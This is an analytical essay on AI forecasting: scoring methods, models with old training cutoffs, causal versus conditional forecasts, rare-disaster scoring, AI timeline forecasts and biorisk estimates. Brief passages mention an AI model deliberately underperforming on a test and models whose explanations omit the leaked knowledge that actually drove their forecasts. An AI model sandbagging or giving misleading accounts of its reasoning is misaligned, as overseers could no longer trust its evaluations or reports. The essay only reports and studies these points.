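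Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group whose members had no accuracy score to worry about. The researchers then asked highly accurate forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so ordinary scoring wouldn't have worked. The forecasters converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers still considered sensible in hindsight.

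The method can fail if forecasters agree on a wrong answer. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could spend days building a model and answer 500 million, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or just write zero. Any of these wins the prize if all three do it. Karger and colleagues show that if everyone knows at least one of them will do the work, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, the others have an incentive to do it too.

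Private information causes a different problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language will ignore it in her forecast if she doubts that the other group has seen it. The researchers propose using large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

These problems look worse for AI forecasters than for people. Two groups of AI systems built on the same model could predict each other almost perfectly while sharing every error, and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet text. Developers could instead reward an AI for predicting the forecasts of a panel of skilled humans. This would probably give sensible forecasts, but it would also limit how good the AI could get, because it would score better by ignoring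 any good argument that the panel was likely to miss.

### Models that have only read old text

The closest substitute for real feedback is to test a model that knows nothing after a certain year. A good model trained only on text from before 1996 could forecast events up to 2026, and developers could score it the same day. Researchers can't test people this way, because people already know what happened in those years. Finnveden hopes that someone will train competent models without data from the last 3 years, the last 30 or possibly even the last 300, and use them to learn which kinds of reasoning work for long-range forecasts.

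Developers can partly test long-range forecasting by asking an older model about events since its training ended, if they keep recent pages out of its searches. For example, they can already test a model whose training stopped in 2023 on three-year questions. But that model is much less capable than a current one, so its mistakes may be a poor guide to those a current model would make.

Building a strong model with an old cutoff is harder because developers have to date an enormous amount of text and keep out old pages that someone has since edited. Finnveden suggests checking whether a page appears in older copies of the web. He also notes that mistaking a new page for an old one is the more serious error, since it may expose the model to the answer, while the opposite mistake only loses a little training data.

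He also suggests training a model on its data in chronological order. Developers could then save copies during training and test each one on the years after its data ends. Smaller trials should show that this doesn't damage a model's abilities before anyone tries it on an expensive one, and developers have to choose the order before a large training run starts. For cutoffs a century or more ago, there may be too little surviving text. Developers could fill the gap with text written by a modern AI, but that AI has been trained on text about later events and may reveal them.

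Even if an old-text model were perfect, the people testing it would know what happened. If they try fifty reasoning strategies on a model whose training text ends in 1985, they may keep one that happens to suit the collapse of the Soviet Union. Using several cutoffs would help, because a strategy would have to work in more than one period. Models with cutoffs every ten years from 1926 to 2016 would supply ten separate decades of ten-year questions. However, the earliest models would have the least text to learn from, and none of those decades had AI systems that could do much of the world's research.

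## What do scorable questions leave out?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wanted to know the chances of the philanthropic project against respiratory infections, so he asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance, which a donor could easily mistake for the project's chance of success.

A nasal spray that prevented 40% of colds would be a great success for the project, but the question would resolve "no". It would also resolve "no" if a vaccine halved colds in 2043, or if the project had no effect on colds but prevented most deaths from flu. It would resolve "yes" if someone else's invention halved colds and the project achieved nothing. A donor also couldn't learn from the answer what another million dollars would change.

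Colds are also hard to measure. The United States doesn't routinely count them, and, according to FutureSearch's system, the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020 to 2026. Suppose there is a 14% chance that colds halve, but only a 50% chance that anyone could prove it if they did, and the question resolves "no" without proof. The right forecast for the question is then 7%, half the chance of the event Alexander cared about.

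A more careful question would fix some of this. But any question precise enough to score leaves out part of what the person asking wants to know, and some of those omissions are hard to fix.

### Choosing the question

A good score doesn't show that anyone needed the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions on forecasting platforms often reflect the interests of competitive forecasters, and that backtests narrow the selection further, to questions that resolve in time to be scored.

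The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find better questions systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The institute's staff turned these into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how learning whether it happened would change their view of extinction.

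The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. One simple formula takes the average size of the change. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%. One event has a 10% chance of happening, and would move her to 11% if it happened and 1% if it didn't. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. Another event would move her to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so the average change is about 0.1 points. The question about the first event is therefore far more informative.

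McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their new questions with ten AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). One of the new questions is whether AI systems will take away many people's basic freedoms somewhere in the world, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

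The popular questions were easy to improve on, because forecasting platforms don't try to find informative questions. Even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The results also depend on eight people's judgements, each made in a minute or less, about what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their views as they expected.

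Which question is most informative also depends on whose uncertainty it is meant to reduce. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about extinction, valued questions about concrete harm. The experts, most of whom put the probability of extinction above 10%, were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the groups were small. But a ministry that commissions forecasts will also have to decide whose uncertainty to reduce, and it can't use a scoring rule to decide that.

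### The reasons behind the number

FutureSearch's 2024 essay *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final probabilities. The author, one of the company's founders, divides a good rationale into facts with sources, reasons that have held up in an argument with someone who disagrees, and models whose numbers other people can change.

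He blames tournaments for the shortage of rationales. A tournament needs dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, so entrants do well by getting each one roughly right and moving on. When he hosted public forecasting sessions, some presenters told him they had spent longer preparing than they would on a typical question in a tournament with big prizes. He once spent half a day on a Supreme Court case he had considered easy, modeling how ideology and lower-court rulings affect the justices, and his models were still improving at the end.

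It can even be unclear how to combine several forecasts without the reasons behind them. Suppose three analysts start with a 50% chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain building, and each ends up at 70%. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three relied on the same informant, the combined probability is still 70%.

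A grant-maker who replied to the essay defended forecasts of "just the numbers", arguing that people use weather forecasts without knowing what goes into them. A large shift in a forecast can be informative even to someone who doesn't trust its level, and a disagreement between two forecasts shows where to ask for reasons. This defence is good if the forecaster has a record on similar questions, but weaker for a question like the one about colds, where the reader has to judge the forecast partly by its reasoning.

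AI forecasters have made rationales much easier to produce. FutureSearch's system gave reasons and sources for its forecast about colds. In its rationale, success depended on meeting every requirement in a chain, but the summary that Alexander quotes doesn't give a probability for each one. A reader who is more optimistic about nasal sprays therefore can't work out how much the forecast should change.

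Linked conditional forecasts would allow this. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person can borrow the structure of another's forecast and put in different probabilities. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 35% chance that regulators approve an effective product in time, a 40% chance that enough people use it if it is approved, and a 50% chance that colds halve if enough people use it. Multiplying these gives 7%. A reader who thinks the chance of enough people using it is 80% gets 14%, and can see that this is where they disagree with the forecaster.

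Explanations can also mislead. In backtests, models' explanations almost never mentioned the knowledge of later events that seemed to have improved their forecasts. In a comment on FutureSearch's essay, someone who works on pharmaceutical research suggested having reviewers check, before the outcome is known, whether the evidence establishes each important claim. That would catch unsupported claims, but it wouldn't show whether the stated claims produced the forecast.

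### Conditional forecasts and the effects of a policy

*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* contrasts the strategist's question, "should we do X?", with the forecaster's, "will Y happen?" Comparing conditional forecasts seems to connect the two questions, but it can be badly misleading even if the forecasts are perfect. For example, a legislator considering an AI safety law could be misled by comparing the chance of serious harm if the law passes with the chance if it doesn't.

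Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. Legislators are more likely to pass a law if the world is dangerous, because they see worrying signs. The law halves the chance of harm in either case.

| World | Chance that the law passes | Chance of harm without the law | Chance of harm with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Calm | 20% | 4% | 2% |

If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that the world is dangerous, so the forecast should be

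0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%.

If the law doesn't pass, there is only a 20% chance that the world is dangerous, so the forecast should be

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%.

The legislator would conclude that the law makes harm about 50% more likely. To find its actual effect, we have to compare the same mix of worlds with and without the law. The chance of harm would be 11% if legislators passed it in every world and 22% if they never passed it. The forecasts of 16.4% and 11.2% are still correct, and any other numbers would earn a worse expected score, so training on outcomes would teach an AI to give these misleading answers.

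Statisticians write the chance of A after observing B as P(A|B), and the chance of A after someone brings B about as P(A|do(B)). The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces deaths slightly, if at all. In Alexander's political example, the Democrats nominating a socialist for president might be a sign of an economic crisis, which would help any Democrat win. A forecaster could therefore give the socialist a better chance than a moderate, even if the moderate would do better in the same circumstances.

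The problem arises when the forecaster doesn't know about something that influences both the decision and the outcome. A forecaster who knew that the world was dangerous would say 20% with the law and 40% without it, which is the right comparison. So a ministry could get better advice by giving a private AI forecaster all the information that will influence its decision. That is easier than sharing it with a public prediction market, but officials may not have written down everything that worries them.

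Another solution is to decide some cases at random, so that the decision can't depend on whether the world is dangerous. This works for small, repeated decisions, such as which of two warnings to show users, but a legislature won't decide on a national AI law at random.

AI forecasters have one advantage over prediction markets here. Traders want to win their bets under the rules as written, but Alexander points out that people can ask an AI to estimate the effect of a decision. FutureSearch added a feature for this after he sent the company a draft of his essay. The effect is the right thing to estimate, but nobody can score the estimate directly because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision.

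A system with good forecasting scores may still estimate effects poorly. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, found that a model's accuracy at forecasting sales didn't indicate how accurately it predicted the effect of a price change. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) reports that four models relied on associations in simulated data when they should have estimated the effect of an intervention. Two of them encoded information about the true effect internally but didn't use it in their forecasts. Further training reduced the error by 52–61% but made forecasts slightly worse.

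These were mostly models that extend series of numbers. AI forecasters built on language models can reason about why a law passed, so they may do better, but we won't be able to tell from their tournament scores.

### Rare disasters

A forecaster who gives a disaster a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1% has understated the risk tenfold, which could easily change a decision. Suppose the disaster would cost $20 billion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $100 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance is 1%, because it saves $200 million on average, but not if the chance is 0.1%, because it then saves only $20 million.

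The Brier score hardly registers the mistake. The expected penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance:

(0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081.

Saying 60% when the true probability is 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, more than 120 times as much as saying 0.1% when the true probability of a disaster is 1%. The forecaster who says 0.1% even scores better on most such questions, because the disaster doesn't happen. If a tournament has 100 independent questions about events with a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens, and saying 0.1% every time then beats saying 1%. The accurate forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 2,000 questions, by which time there would have been about 20 disasters.

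Alexander found a similar gap when he asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for the treaty might care a lot about which is right, but if the true chance is 1%, Preseen's expected penalty is only 0.00014.

The Brier score can even rate a forecast that rules out a disaster above one that warns of it. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that it penalizes forecasts of zero too little. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0% has an expected penalty 0.0001 above the minimum, while one who says 2.5% has an expected penalty 0.000225 above it. Most people would rather be advised by the second forecaster, who at least warned them.

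Other proper scores treat small probabilities more seriously. Under the logarithmic score, saying 0.1% instead of 1% costs about two-thirds as much as saying 60% instead of 70%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a score for events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who says q gets 1 − q whether or not there is an earthquake, plus log q, which is negative, if there is one. If the true chance is p, her expected score is

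p log q + 1 − q,

which is highest when q = p. So she still does best by being honest, and ruling out an earthquake that then happens costs her dearly.

A different scoring rule can penalize the error more heavily, but disasters would still be rare. With the logarithmic score, the accurate forecaster would still need about 1,070 questions for her expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Similarly, the founder of FutureSearch writes that even after years of tournaments, superforecasters have rarely seen enough suitable questions resolve to learn to tell 0.1% from 1%.

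If forecasters were judged only by the disasters that happened, someone who predicts a crash every week would look like the best forecaster of crashes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that giving extra weight to extreme outcomes makes a proper score improper, so forecasters no longer do best by reporting what they believe.

### Ranges, open-ended questions and simulated worlds

Newer question formats recover some of what a yes-or-no question loses. An AI forecaster could give a range for how much colds will fall, instead of the chance that they will halve. A 40% fall would then count as most of a success. Metaculus lets forecasters give a range of numbers or dates for each branch of a conditional question, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

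Ranges can also help with disasters that have common, milder versions. Flu kills people every year, so researchers can check whether a forecaster's upper estimates are sensible against each winter's deaths. This gives some evidence of how well the forecaster would forecast a severe epidemic, but much less for a kind of disaster that has never happened, such as an AI takeover.

To answer an open-ended question, a forecaster has to supply the possible answers as well as their probabilities. Someone could ask an AI what is most likely to reduce colds by 2040, and it might suggest cleaner indoor air, which they hadn't considered. This helps people who don't know what to ask. An answer is easy to score if it is a name or a place, but if it is an explanation, someone has to judge whether it was right.

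A set of linked questions can cover more of a concern than a single question can. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is emerging. For the colds project, these might cover vaccine trials, sales of air cleaners and the number of people who use a nasal spray. A cluster shows more of the model behind a forecast and gives more chances to find where that model is wrong. But a forecaster can score well on the separate questions without understanding how they bear on colds.

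Researchers can use simulated worlds to score answers about causes and rare events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade and fight. An AI forecaster reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60, then forecasts as far ahead as turn 270. To test a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and run the new version. Each version has its own outcome, so they can score a forecast about the changed game against what happens in it.

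The researchers have tried this with two changes, making a civilization a republic and giving it 500 gold. They report small positive gains for all nine models in both trials. However, Claude Opus 4.5 got a Brier score of 0.360 on the questions about becoming a republic, which is worse than always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, too small to test causal forecasting properly.

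Simulations can also produce as many shocks as researchers want. In a related analysis, a model forecast a range for how much money each civilization would have. On the longest-range questions, about half of the outcomes fell below the model's 10th percentile, when only about a tenth should have. The model seriously underestimated how badly things could go, and discovering this from real events would have taken a long time.

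Scores on ForecastBench-Sim's yes-or-no questions correlate at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so forecasting events in the game Freeciv seems to test some of the same skills. But Freeciv has fixed rules, and its opponents are simple programs. A model could learn what happens when a Freeciv civilization becomes a republic without knowing how AI companies would respond to a new law.

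### A public body of AI forecasts

In May 2026 a FutureSearch researcher proposed a more radical change, in which AI systems would build a public body of knowledge about AI strategy, with forecasts as only one part of it. Most platforms ask questions they can score because people need prizes or profits to spend time on forecasting. An AI can work just as hard without a prize, even on a question that nobody will ever resolve. The systems would divide hard questions into research tasks, store their conclusions for later use and trace important claims back to their sources. Grants would pay for the work, so nobody would have a commercial reason to push a particular conclusion.

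The researcher tested the idea with twelve broad questions, such as whether AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power. AI systems broke these into narrower questions and then into forecasting questions. The researcher picked the three most promising forecasting questions for each broad question, 36 in all, and an agent built on Claude Opus wrote ten research questions for each. The researcher then chose the five most interesting sets of research questions, had agents investigate every question in them, and used a simple prompt to turn the findings into forecasts.

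The researcher scored the AI out of ten on each task. Ten meant it was ready to use, and five meant it would need a lot of extra engineering.

| Task | Mark |
|---|---|
| Identifying important questions | 9 |
| Finding forecastable questions that bear on them | 6.5 |
| Writing useful research questions | 7.5 |
| Doing the research | 7 |
| Forecasting from the evidence | 6.5 |

Some of the faults were basic. The AI wrote questions about outdated models and about benchmarks on which AI systems already had near-perfect scores, and it often chose deadlines that were too early to be interesting. One question asked whether a leading Western AI company would confirm that a model had deliberately underperformed on a test without being told to. The AI relied too heavily on the absence of such behaviour in about 3,000 records of earlier models and thought too little about how more capable models might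 behave.

The experiment shows that AI can sometimes turn a vague concern into sensible questions, research them and explain its forecasts. This is encouraging for choosing questions and supplying missing rationales, especially since McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews to write their questions. But a person picked the best results at two stages, the marks are one person's impressions, and no human team did the same work for comparison. The experiment also didn't test whether the AI could estimate a law's effect or tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

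Working on questions that will never resolve also has a drawback, because developers would have to judge much of the output by whether readers found it convincing. Argument mappers have this weakness, and forecasting was supposed to avoid it. Developers could get stricter feedback on question choice by mixing AI-written questions with those from the expert interviews. Forecasters who didn't know which were which could then estimate how much each answer would change their minds.

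## Do forecasts help with AI timelines and AI policy?

One argument for putting forecasting first is that it applies directly to AI, where mistakes may do the most harm. Many decisions about AI depend on a date or a threshold. A company needs safeguards in place before it has a model dangerous enough to require them, and it has to choose in advance which test result will count as dangerous. A legislature has to allow for the time a law takes to come into force, because even a well-written law will be late if it takes three years and the danger is two years away.

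A decision can depend on AI timelines without requiring a precise forecast, and better forecasts matter most when the precaution is expensive. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion now on safeguards that it will need only if a dangerous capability arrives within two years, in which case not having them would cost $20 billion. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance is above 5%, so a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 60% should both tell the company to go ahead. If the only effective safeguard is a pause that costs $8 billion, the chance has to be above 40%, and the company needs to know which forecaster is right.

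### How well have people forecast AI progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By the time of scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score that language models later achieved on a mathematics benchmark, 7.2% to the score on a general knowledge benchmark, and 20.1% to the score on a reading benchmark. Experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

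The four results weren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000, therefore understates the chance of all four. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts, for this reason, see the underestimates since 2022 as one big correlated failure that even good forecasters sometimes have. That is a fair defence of the 2022 forecasts, although the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%. It's a weaker defence of later forecasts, because by then forecasters had seen AI move faster than they expected.

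The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they weren't sceptical about all technology. It cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a government can't settle how dangerous AI is by asking whoever scored best.

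Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one survey from late 2025 that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

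The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. It also warns that the problem set changes over time, so later scores may be lower, although the question will resolve at 33% or above. A reader commented that the set in use at the time of the survey had only 15 programming problems. On that set, 33% is five problems and 14% is about two, so the forecast was too low by about three problems. The previous leaders had each solved one problem, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

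Something similar happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

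Not everyone has underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert's result is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
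| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did fairly well on most of the benchmarks, though they overestimated one. They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory, which matter more for most laws. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show whose timelines to trust. An older survey asked AI experts about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their forecasts "just right" overall, but acknowledges that deciding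 when AI reached a milestone is often subjective.

### Different milestones and different dates

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates for two milestones. LEAP's latest timelines, from April and May, are for a third milestone.

| Milestone | What AI has to do | Forecast |
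|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

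The first milestone could come well before the third because of how they are defined. An AI could do all of a company's AI research and still be a poor lawyer, or cost too much to replace one. But the second milestone requires more skill than LEAP's AGI, and the AI Futures Project still expects it decades sooner.

LEAP's experts give an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this treats the medians as one person's forecasts, which is only approximately right. The lowest AI Futures forecast for a harder skill level is 35% before 2028. LEAP's definition also requires that AGI be on sale and that a majority of the panel agree it exists. Those requirements might add a few years, but they can't plausibly explain most of the gap between the forecasts.

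The last requirement makes the answers harder to interpret, since respondents have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to correct one report because of an error about a question framed this way.

The forecasts also rest on different assumptions and evidence. In its figures for AI researchers, AI Futures assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The figures also draw on a report METR published on 5 November, six months after LEAP's survey. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

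That surprised even forecasters with short timelines. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

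The AI Futures Project's two earlier updates of 2026 had moved the same way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If updates are equally likely to go either way, three in a row will agree about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters keep underestimating AI.

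Outsiders can't check the new evidence properly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work suggests slower progress. Inside OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both sides may be reading their evidence correctly, because models can improve quickly on well-defined tests while still struggling with messier work.

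At least one of these disputes should look different by the start of 2028. But "Superhuman AI Researcher" would make a poor tournament question, because the answer depends on what a company would choose in a situation it may never face. An outside judge would need the company's internal data, and Anthropic has just shown that it is willing to release little of its own.

Until then, a government has to plan despite the disagreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He rejects any plan that assumes it will arrive later, and any plan that fails if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. This seems sensible, and it makes a better timeline forecast less valuable, because a government that followed this advice would prepare for an early date with or without the better forecast.

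### How well do AI forecasters predict AI?

There is very little direct evidence. AI was one of 17 question categories in FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, but Metaculus published the results by type of question, not by topic. We couldn't have learned much from a breakdown by topic anyway, since the 99 questions shared with the Pros average only about six per category.

Astral Codex Ten writes that the top AI forecasters, like the top human ones, have underestimated AI progress. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize) that year, a forecast the essay counts as a failure. But a list of failures can't show how often AI forecasters are wrong, since people are more likely to remember surprises.

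A proper test would collect forecasts first and score them later. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes forecasts of this kind, which nobody can score yet. GPT-5.4, the most optimistic model, predicted that the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027, or from 64.7% to 82% with tools such as web search.

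Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs on eight tasks, trained each new version, and asked five leading models to predict how much each change would help or hurt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. It also underestimated the largest effects, typically predicting 1.2 times the usual effect when the real one was twice the usual size.

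Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate large changes. This resembles the human record on AI progress, but it isn't necessarily a bias. A forecaster who can't tell brilliant ideas from merely good ones should predict moderate gains for both, so she will underestimate the brilliant ones. If her predictions vary exactly as much as her knowledge justifies, the slope of her predictions against the outcomes will equal R². All five models had slopes above their R² values (0.61 against 0.49 for Claude), so if anything they predicted changes that were too large.

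This experiment is about individual changes to small programs. A model could be good at judging them and still be unable to predict whether AI progress as a whole is about to speed up.

### Breaks in the trend

There are good reasons to expect AI forecasters to miss an acceleration in AI progress. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells the language models it compares that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is usually right for questions about elections or treaties. For AI, Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual winning method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may do worse than reasoning from a big idea. Here the idea is scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

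Extending the trend is better than assuming no change, but it still fails if progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every eight months and is now one hour. A forecaster who extends the trend expects eight hours in two years. If the doubling time falls to four months, the actual length will be 64 hours.

Training on resolved questions can make this worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI progress accelerates sharply. If a developer trains a model on questions from a two-year period, there is a 64% chance (0.8²) that the period includes no acceleration. Every forecast that allowed for one would then score slightly worse than a forecast that ruled it out, so training would teach the model to rule it out, even if the developer added more questions from the same two years.

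Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't work, because the AI just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what follows. Raising every estimate would have been a mistake in the 2025 survey, where respondents needed to raise their forecasts of revenue but lower their forecasts of public concern. Asking for a forecast conditional on fast progress is more promising in principle, but when the institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

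### Biological risk and the choice of safeguards

Forecasts can help with policy without settling when AGI will arrive. For example, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that risk would change if language models gained specific abilities, and if governments or companies adopted various safeguards.

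The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if language models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since the epidemic would kill 100,000 people or more. A safeguard that removed half of the increase would save at least 600 lives a year on average. These figures assume that AI causes the whole increase, which a conditional forecast can't establish, but they help a ministry judge how much a safeguard is worth. A company can adopt a safeguard when a model passes the virology test, and since it can test each new model, it doesn't need to know what year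 one will pass.

Researchers can check some of the beliefs behind an estimate of 0.3% annual risk, though nobody can check the estimate itself within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial by Active Site, which tested in mid-2025 how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of an outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved much closer together. They also forecast that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement in skills.

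A law triggered by a change in a company's risk rating could apply much earlier than one triggered by laboratory evidence. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. So forecasters underestimated AI as measured by a company's rating, while the laboratory trial made most of them slightly less worried.

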